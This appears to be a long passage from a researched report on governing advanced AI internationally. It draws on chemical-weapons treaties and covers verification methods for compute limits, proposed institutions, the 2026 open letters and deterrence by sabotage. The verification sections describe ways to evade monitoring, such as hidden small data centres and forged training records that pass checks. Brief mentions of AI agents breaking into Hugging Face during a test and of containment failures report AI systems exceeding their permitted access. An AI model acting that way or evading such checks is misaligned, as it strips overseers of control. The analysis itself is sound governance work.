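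The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, but this did not rule out undeclared weapons. Six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, though the general-purpose criterion already made it illegal to use one as a weapon.

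The CWC allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. According to Wasil and colleagues, only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours, can stop an inspection. Inspectors can arrive at the border with 12 hours' notice, but the host then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. The host may also cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, as long as it tries to answer the inspectors' concerns in other ways.

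No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes both this and the BWC's lack of verification. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but governments also have reasons not to request one. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site. If the accused government cleans up the site before inspectors arrive, the inspection will seem to clear it. The accused can also demand an inspection in return.

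### What the inspectors could and couldn't do in Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia persuaded its ally Syria to join the CWC instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Within a year, in the middle of a civil war, an international operation had removed them from the country, and an American ship destroyed the most dangerous ones at sea. Inspectors couldn't have done this alone. The United States and Russia backed them, and the Syrian government had reason to fear air strikes if it refused to cooperate.

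Syrian forces nevertheless kept using chemical weapons. Some contained chlorine, which is banned as a weapon but isn't on any of the schedules because water companies and factories everywhere need it. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, so Syria evidently hadn't given up everything. That November Russia vetoed a renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that identified those responsible. OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting to let the organisation assign blame itself. Its investigators then held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

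The OPCW could do little more, since it has no power to impose sanctions or arrest anyone. President Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW said Syria might have more than 100 sites connected with chemical weapons. Assad's government had declared fewer than 30. Inspectors had suspected for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't find out how much was missing without a cooperative government.

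### The Australia Group

Iraq made the chemical weapons it used against Iran in the 1980s partly from ingredients and equipment bought from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought together governments that wanted to prevent such sales. The group they formed, the Australia Group, now has 43 members, including the EU but not China or Russia. It keeps common lists of chemical ingredients, pathogens and equipment, including fermenters of 20 litres or more. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, but if one has refused a sale, the others are expected to consult it before approving a similar one. This makes it harder for a buyer to get the goods from another member.

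The Australia Group gives the biological ban some practical support that the BWC itself lacks. But Iran and other importers argue that the group violates the promise in both treaties to share technology for peaceful purposes, and this dispute over export refusals is now holding up the BWC working group. Members of the Australia Group can answer that the treaties also forbid them to help anyone make weapons. Still, importers can fairly complain that an outside group judges them even when they belong to the treaties and have followed the rules.

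### Why the two treaties came out differently

An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and making that much takes large amounts of particular ingredients and factories that can handle corrosive or poisonous materials. Biological agents can be grown from a vial, and one gram of bacteria becomes a tonne after about 20 doublings, so a government can destroy its stock before an inspection and replace it afterwards. Counting material, the basis of nuclear safeguards, is therefore of little use for inspecting biological weapons.

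Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that officials once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. Lewis also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998 as a mistake about biological weapons, but the evidence in that case was a soil sample said to contain an ingredient of a nerve agent. The case therefore shows that chemical evidence can mislead too.

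Industry also influenced both negotiations. American chemical companies helped design the CWC's inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify it. They were tired of being associated with poison gas, and they would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade with non-members. Drug companies had more valuable secrets to protect and no comparable benefit to gain, so they resisted the biological protocol.

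Armies valued chemical weapons more than biological ones, which made chemical weapons harder to ban but also gave governments a reason to insist on verification. By the time governments agreed on verification, chemical weapons had lost some of their appeal to well-equipped armies. Timing also helped, because governments finished the CWC in 1992, after the Cold War had ended and Moscow had accepted foreign inspectors at its missile sites. When they concluded the BWC, the Soviet Union still rejected such visits.

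### What this suggests for AI

Many analysts conclude that an AI agreement would need inspectors. Wasil and colleagues base this conclusion on the contrast between the two treaties, and add that members should get something in return, as the OPCW's members get training and help with peaceful chemistry. But two treaties are weak evidence for a general rule, and the conditions that made chemical weapons easier to inspect may also have made governments more willing to give them up.

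*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for controlling computing power, because the convention's inspectors deal with ingredients and factories that have legitimate uses. Chips are easier to track than chemicals in that fewer plants make them. Thousands of plants make chemicals relevant to inspectors, while fewer than two dozen made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A trained model, however, is more like a bacterial culture, because someone can hide one copy, delete the rest before an inspection and make as many as they like afterwards.

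*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and argues that permitting civilian AI while restricting military AI is "structurally impossible", because they are the same technology. But chlorine is the same chemical in a waterworks and in a bomb, and governments banned one use while permitting the other. The better objection is that AI use leaves less evidence. A chemist can find traces of sarin in soil weeks after an attack, but nothing comparable shows what a chip computed last month. The CWC also lets host countries log off their computers during inspections to protect secrets, which would work badly for AI because inspectors would need to examine those computers.

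Lewis doubts that a broad agreement is realistic, because each additional participant makes it harder to reach. The CWC, with 193 members, is a counterexample, though the United States and the Soviet Union had made it easier to reach by agreeing in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. That pattern, in which the two biggest holders agree on the main question and others then join, fits Lewis's view that an AI agreement has to include China.

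The general-purpose criterion gives AI negotiators a way to avoid a problem with the American chip rules, which is that designers build products to fit just below each published limit. A treaty could permanently ban certain purposes, such as using AI to develop pathogens as weapons, and use lists of chips or models only to decide what inspectors check. This would do much less to prevent accidents. OpenAI had no hostile purpose when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a ban on hostile purposes wouldn't have covered the test. A limit on frontier models would also require AI developers to stop making their best products, which the CWC did not require of chemical companies.

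## Could an agreement limiting AI be verified?

Verification means gathering evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Nobody has yet tried to verify an international limit on AI. Researchers have produced mostly designs and calculations, and a few prototypes.

The evidence inspectors need depends on the rule. To verify a ceiling on training compute, they would have to know roughly how many operations each large training run used. If governments banned certain kinds of training, such as training models to break into computers, inspectors would also have to know about the data and code. If an agreement required safety tests before release, inspectors would have to confirm that the company released the same model it tested and that the test could detect the danger. Limits on use are the most demanding to verify, because they apply to every copy of a model for as long as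 anyone runs it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into four claims that a verifier must confirm: companies did the computing they declared, the declared computing followed the rules, the declared data centres were not used for other large-scale computing, and there are no undeclared data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would do so on whichever claim was hardest to check, so excellent evidence for three claims is of little use without evidence for the fourth.

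### One training run in numbers

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and someone carries one out on H100s. Each chip can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips. At 40% utilisation, one chip does this much in a day:

989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.42 × 10¹⁹ operations

The whole run therefore takes:

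10²⁶ ÷ (3.42 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.92 million chip-days

2.92 million ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 97.5 days

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kW each, while large installations can use about 1.25 kW per chip. The total is:

30,000 × 1 to 1.25 kW ≈ 30 to 38 MW

That is about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes use. An outsider could see the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and estimate the most computing it could do in three months. But the building would look much the same from outside if it were serving a chatbot to millions of people or training several smaller models.

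Newer chips reduce the number needed. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, so some 13,000 of them could do the same work in the same time. Better algorithms have a larger effect. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, developers could match the original model with an eighth of the compute. The training run would then need 3,750 H100s drawing 4 or 5 MW, which is well under the treaty's limit.

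Developers can also spread training over several sites. Slow links between sites make this less efficient, but the methods are improving. Six sites with 5,000 H100s each would draw only 5 or 6 MW per site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

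Published proposals for a strict ceiling range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁴, the run above would need only about 300 H100s. A lower limit covers more of the dangerous models but is much harder to verify, and the limit has to keep falling as algorithms improve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that governments probably can't contain any given capability forever. On this view, verification is useful because it lets governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities reach everyone.

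### Finding data centres from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods. Five need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion: satellite images, electricity data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. Governments already use all five for other purposes. Economists have also used electricity data to check whether China's official growth figures were too high.

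Satellites work well for finding large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s might cover only 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers, which are rare on small commercial buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which software found every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

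Electricity data have the same limitation. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which inspectors could plausibly investigate one by one. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and many ordinary businesses also use that much power. A government might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though this would be difficult at the top of that range.

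### Counting the chips

Since data centres can be small or hidden, most proposals also include tracking chips. The idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that monitors count advanced chips at the factory and follow them through packaging and sale, with an international register recording who owns each one. If chips went missing on the way, their last holder would have to explain. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so tracking them is easier than looking for every building that might contain them.

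A register would work best for new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and that researchers could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. It estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. The training run above needs 3% of those unaccounted-for chips. For several years, inspectors would have to rely on governments to declare the chips they already had, though old chips become less important as new ones get faster.

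Inspectors would also have to check that the owners still had their chips. They could visit data centres, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras. Location checks, which Nvidia is already introducing for export controls, could reduce the number of visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export enforcement to test methods that a treaty might need later.

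As with containers of plutonium, inspectors can check a random sample of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 4,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each chip keeps a record of its work, an inspector who picks one at random has a 96% chance of missing the run. The chance of missing it 57 times is:

0.96⁵⁷ ≈ 0.10

So inspecting 57 chips gives a 90% chance of catching the company. Shavit's more careful calculation is that about 60 chips a year would need to be inspected for a training run slightly above 10²⁶ operations.

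Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors worldwide would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. Shavit assumed a world with the computing power of 30 million H100s. Chip sales to the end of 2025, plus what Nvidia alone expects to make in 2026, come to over 40 million, which would raise the requirement to roughly 330 inspectors. The cost of inspectors is therefore not the main obstacle. The calculation depends on chips that keep trustworthy records of their work, and nobody has installed such a system.

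### Finding out what the chips did

In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random, on average once every ten days, and copies the part of the model in its memory to storage. It also saves a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. If the owner later changes the copy, it no longer matches the hash. An inspector can ask the owner to explain how that part of the model was produced.

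Some of the necessary security features exist. Nvidia and Huawei, among others, have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run a program that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. But a treaty would need features that can withstand a government with the chip in its own building, whereas companies' customers want protection from ordinary hackers. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair faults in the silicon itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

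Separate monitoring devices would avoid some of this, because both governments could examine a simple device more easily than an AI chip. One version would record the data that passes between chips, though the most thorough form would require new networking hardware, since many of these connections are proprietary or inside the chip's package. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only what enters and leaves the data centre. A recorder would store a hash and timestamp for all the traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. Neither side would have to trust thousands of AI chips, but both would have to be sure that the recorder covered every connection.

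Other devices could measure power use, which shows roughly how hard the chips are working. Inspectors could then compare the total with the work the company declared. A company with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year, so the forbidden run would take up:

2.92 million ÷ 36.5 million ≈ 8%

Inspectors who could account for 95% of the company's computing would notice something was missing. If the company had a million chips, the run would be only 0.8% of the total, and small measurement errors could hide it. Accounting gets less useful as the total grows, as it does at large nuclear plants that process powders and liquids.

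### Re-running part of the training

A company could also prove how it trained a model by keeping a record of the data in order, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, but an inspector can choose a few saved copies, repeat the training from each one to the next, and check whether the results match. The inspector has to allow some error, because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic add up.

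Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and 5% of them are false. Re-running 45 random segments gives a good chance of picking at least one false one:

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

For the 10²⁶ run, those 45 segments would take about 132,000 chip-days, or more than four months on 1,000 H100s. Shorter segments would take less computing time, but the company would have to save more copies of the model, each of which can take up terabytes.

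An inspector who picks a false segment to check may not recognise it as false. Researchers have tested this kind of check and shown that a forged record can pass. A treaty would make the problem harder, because a government has the real record to start from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Companies could partly address this by committing to their data and settings before training starts. Shavit also suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Shavit left finding a reliable method as an open problem, and two years later *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed detecting forged data and code as unsolved.

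### Protecting secrets

Checking what chips were used for is much more intrusive than counting them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, notes that a verifier may need access to the data and code. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Some data centres also do military or intelligence work, so a government could reasonably fear that an inspector or monitoring device was there to spy.

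The usual proposal is a trusted cluster, a small data centre with no connection to the outside world. The verifier supplies and guards the computers, so it knows they run the tests correctly. The company or government under inspection guards the exits and checks everything that leaves. The inspected party brings in its model and training record, the computers run tests agreed in advance, and only a short result comes out. A pass or fail is a single bit, while a model with a trillion parameters usually takes up about two trillion bytes, so the verifier can't easily carry the model away in the result.

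No two rival governments have built a trusted cluster, and choosing its chips would be difficult. An American inspector repeating training done on Huawei chips would have to either trust Huawei chips or get the Chinese company to rewrite its program for other chips. Using software to emulate one chip on another can take around 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

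Less sensitive information is easier to share. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so governments might also be able to exchange lists of data centres. Inspectors could avoid entering a secret site by having randomly chosen chips brought to a neutral place, with the storage removed. Military data centres would still be a problem, because a government could do forbidden training in them if the agreement exempted them, and many generals would oppose an agreement that included them.

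### Asking the staff

Large AI projects involve many people. The published lists of contributors have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

For a group of 20 it is only 18%. The chances aren't really independent either, because a government that threatens one employee usually threatens all of them. As AI does more of the building of AI, fewer people will know what a project is doing.

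Governments already encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. Those people had American courts to protect them, but an engineer on a secret military project in China or the United States would take a much greater risk. Regular private interviews with all staff could help, since talking to an inspector would no longer mark anyone as an informer.

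Staff are especially important if an agreement restricts research as well as chips. Research restrictions matter because better algorithms would otherwise keep weakening any limit on compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses how to verify them but leaves open which research to forbid. That will be hard to decide, because the same idea can make a medical model cheaper and a dangerous one possible. New ideas are also hard to detect because they don't show up in satellite images.

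### How soon could this work?

The methods differ widely in how close they are to use:

| Method | What it can reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared data centres | In use, but weak below about 10 MW |
| Chip register | Missing new chips | Design that builds on existing export controls |
| Data centre inspections | Whether declared chips are present | Possible now |
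| Chips that report their work | Forbidden training | Some security features exist, but not the whole system |
| Network monitoring | Undeclared work in known data centres | Mostly designs |
| Partial re-running | False training records | Tested in research, but forgeries can pass |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | In use in other fields |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates inspections as ready to use, but notes that they need a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips, but they expect most other methods to need years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests, a little more optimistically, that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres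 "within a few years" if they made a serious effort.

Funding for this work has been small so far. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found $4.1 million in grants for secure monitoring hardware in 2024, enough to buy fewer than 140 H100s, and another $2 million to $10 million announced for related work in 2025. More money would speed up the engineering, but these estimates also assume that governments want to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart argue that an agreement could begin soon if governments let inspectors into their data centres, because access can replace technology. That is true for counting chips but less convincing for checking what the chips do, because an inspector standing next to a server can't see what it is computing.

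### After training

A limit on training compute covers less of the risk as developers move more computing to later stages. They train finished models further and let them work longer on each answer. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Scher and Thiergart propose separating training from inference by grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the constant updates that large training runs need. This looks practical because it requires only small changes to existing equipment. But some newer training consists largely of a model generating answers and learning from the good ones, which makes training harder to distinguish from inference. Slow connections also would not stop someone from using a dangerous model that already exists.

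Safety tests could catch some dangerous models before release. Confidential computing may soon let an inspector test a model without copying it and confirm that the company later runs the same one. The tests themselves are less dependable. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report says that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. An inspector could therefore confirm that a model had passed its tests even though the tests had missed a danger.

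To limit how people use a model, inspectors would need to know where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model inside a few very secure data centres and watching those closely. That might work for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, but not for drones and other weapons that carry their own AI. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, detailed rules on such devices would probably face severe political obstacles.

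An agreement cannot control open-weight models once they are published, and many of them run on ordinary computers. Shavit rejects checking people's personal computers as unacceptable, and most democracies would agree. Any limits would therefore have to apply before publication. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private, so Beijing could fairly complain that this rule would burden China more.

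## What new agreements and institutions have been proposed?

Most proposals for governing AI internationally borrow from an organisation that already exists. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four models: a scientific commission, a body that sets safety standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership that gives poorer countries access to AI, and a joint laboratory for safety research. The UN's scientific panel now does much of the work proposed for the commission.

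Later in 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the literature in *International AI Institutions* and counted seven models. They separated bodies that coordinate regulation from bodies that enforce restrictions, which is a useful change, because publishing a standard asks little of governments and enforcing a limit asks a lot. The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who would join | What they would give up | Who would enforce it | Why they might accept |
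|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | States with frontier developers | Secrecy about large AI projects | Inspectors, backed by governments | Assurance about rivals |
| Joint laboratory | States willing to pay | Money, and in one version their own frontier AI | The members | Access to research and models |
| Certification | Most states, or most developers | Freedom to set their own safety rules | Governments that control markets | Access to those markets |
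| Limits on development | The United States and China first | More powerful AI | Members, through sanctions or sabotage | Fear of losing control of AI |
| Deterrence | Nobody | Hope of dominance | Each state for itself | Fear of sabotage |

### An inspection agency

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two other company leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA". The agency would cover all projects above some threshold of capability or compute and exempt smaller ones. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a model. Each country would still decide what an AI may say.

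This agency would have more power than the real IAEA, which can report a violation but can't order a government to shut a plant. The proposal doesn't explain why governments would agree to give it that power. Under the nuclear bargain, countries without nuclear weapons got help with reactors. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar reward for AI, such as access to models or computing power, but the United States and China already have both. The IAEA also refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where these two countries could veto any punishment.

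*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes using the existing AI safety institutes rather than spending years building a new organisation. The institutes would audit projects above a compute threshold and could pause any whose risks were unacceptable. However, each institute would often be judging its own country's companies, and the British one has already found that the US government can interrupt its access to American models.

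### A joint laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share equipment that none of them could easily afford alone. Ho and colleagues propose a similar AI Safety Project, with leading researchers, plenty of computing power and access to advanced models. Members would give up little except money, so this is one of the easier proposals to accept. It is also one of the least restrictive, since companies could carry on as before. Ho and colleagues worry that companies wouldn't share their models, and that the project would draw safety researchers away from those companies.

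In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a far more ambitious version, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other such work. The proposal resembles the Baruch Plan more than CERN. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, but a laboratory with the world's most powerful models would have to keep secrets, including from some of the countries funding it.

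Ho and colleagues see a similar problem with their proposed partnership for access to AI. The partnership could offer safe models to countries as a reward for joining a wider agreement, but if the best models are general-purpose and easy to copy, sharing them also spreads any dangerous abilities they have.

### Certification and market access

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It can't ground a plane, but other governments act on its findings. In 2015, after it reported serious gaps in Thailand's supervision, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights.

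Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could likewise refuse AI from countries without a certificate. Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, developed the idea with others in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Members would also refuse goods made with uncertified AI, and would withhold chips and other inputs from uncertified countries. This would give a small country a strong reason to comply. But as AI becomes part of ordinary work, customs officers would struggle to tell which goods were made with it.

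In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed certifying AI models rather than countries. The certifying body would resemble Finra, which American brokers fund to police themselves under government supervision. Leading AI companies would fund the new body, and most of its board would be independent experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, their models would have to pass the body's tests to be sold in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Hassabis said the body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

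Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Hassabis's plan for a body that he wanted running by the end of the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, so the companies differ mainly on who should have final authority. In September, however, the companies signed a White House accord on voluntary measures with no formal means of enforcement, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes.

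The plan has little to offer China. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that the plan's only incentive for foreign companies to take part is access to the American market, while China wants an organisation open to all countries. A Chinese developer that earns most of its money at home could do without American sales. If it publishes its models' weights, Americans could probably still download them.

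### Treaties that limit development

The first detailed drafts date from 2023. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) combined ideas from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. They proposed that members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, because better algorithms would keep weakening it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale. Owners of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. At 40% utilisation, the largest unmonitored group could do:

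16 × 3.42 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations a day

It would pass 10²² operations in 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit therefore makes the ban fairly hard to evade but does little to enforce the lower threshold.

The draft would also restrict research, which its authors admit is "normally a bad idea". If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a legal training run could match R1 in less than two years, so the cap would soon become ineffective without limits on research.

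The United States and China would govern the agreement through a joint council, which could later admit other countries. Countries that stayed out could not have AI chips. Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt a forbidden project. The halt might last decades. The authors concede that the United States would lose its lead, that companies and investors would lose money, and that neither government is worried enough to sign. They therefore suggest starting with transparency measures.

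They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify nearly any sacrifice, and that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their conclusion follows if the 10% figure is roughly right, but that figure comes from surveys and expert guesses. A government that thinks the chance is one in ten thousand has little reason to accept decades of restrictions.

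Red lines would require governments to give up less because they rule out only particular AI abilities or uses. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They didn't specify the lines, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Jackson (2025), in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, gives examples such as AI that launches nuclear weapons, conducts mass surveillance or copies itself without human intervention. By early December 2026, governments had not reached a binding agreement on red lines.

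Another group went further in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe, CyberScoop reported.

### What the open letters of 2026 ask for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July 2026 by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories reasoned that no company or country can slow down alone without falling behind. News reports presented the statement as a call for a slowdown, which goes further than what it requested.

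Some signatories had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. That is a good argument for preparing the tools, even for people who doubt they should be used.

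*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for an AI slowdown now and proposes three steps. First, companies would admit permanent outside evaluators, which requires no government action. Second, companies in democracies would agree to limit the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product normally risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asks for a waiver. The third step is coordination with China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

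Amodei also wants tighter chip controls, so that China doesn't overtake the United States in the meantime. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* finds a tension in this, citing a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but having fewer chips doesn't make it stop. A two-player model can't predict what Beijing will do, but it suggests that sharing evidence of accidents deserves more attention than Amodei gave it.

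The newspaper also doubts his third stage, a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares the limit to the missile talks of the 1970s, but satellites could count missiles, and nobody has an instrument that measures self-improvement.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within two days. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

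About 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower request on 13 October. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents and eventually publish it. Developers would have to report containment failures, and should keep such models off outside networks until better methods exist. One signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that countries could share reports, as they do after plane crashes, without adopting the same regulations.

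Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who didn't sign, attributes the recent break-ins to bad engineering rather than existential danger. That is hardly an argument against this proposal, since containment standards are meant to address bad engineering. The scientists themselves called some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, raises a more relevant objection. She considers the EU's own AI law sufficient, but that law can't make an American company report an accident to Brazil.

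### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was close to dominance or expected it to lose control of the AI. The government could start by hacking a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that no state aware of the threat should expect to win by racing.

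The paper proposes that governments make the standoff safer by explaining in advance how they would respond and by building large data centres far from cities. It also proposes controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and more chip production at home.

Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but a saboteur would have to strike on a prediction. Suppose a state values the loss from a rival's dominance at 100 and the expected cost of a conflict at 20. It gains from attacking whenever it thinks the chance of dominance is above:

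20 ÷ 100 = 20%

So it would attack even if it thought there was a 75% chance of a false alarm. (The numbers are invented, but the more a government believes that whoever wins AI wins everything, the less evidence it needs.)

Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. An AI developer could likewise restart from a saved copy of its model. Unlike Iran, the United States and China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

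Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines, and that spies can watch projects that need huge data centres and many employees. This answers critics who demand certainty, but not those who worry about false alarms. Their most persuasive point is that the threat of sabotage could push rivals towards an agreement on verification.

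### The case against new bodies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. For example, expensive tests could keep out new competitors. Hassabis would reduce this risk by exempting start-ups and universities. But the testing body he proposes would depend on money from the companies it tests, so government would need to protect its independence, as it does Finra's.

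International bodies are also slow. Ho and colleagues note that a frontier model is outdated and widely available a year later. They suggest that a small group of leading states could deal with urgent risks first, though countries that didn't help write the rules may be harder to recruit later.

People also die because of delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised ones, such as those that drive cars. Those exemptions would preserve some of the benefits, but not the faster medical progress that Amodei expects from much more capable models.

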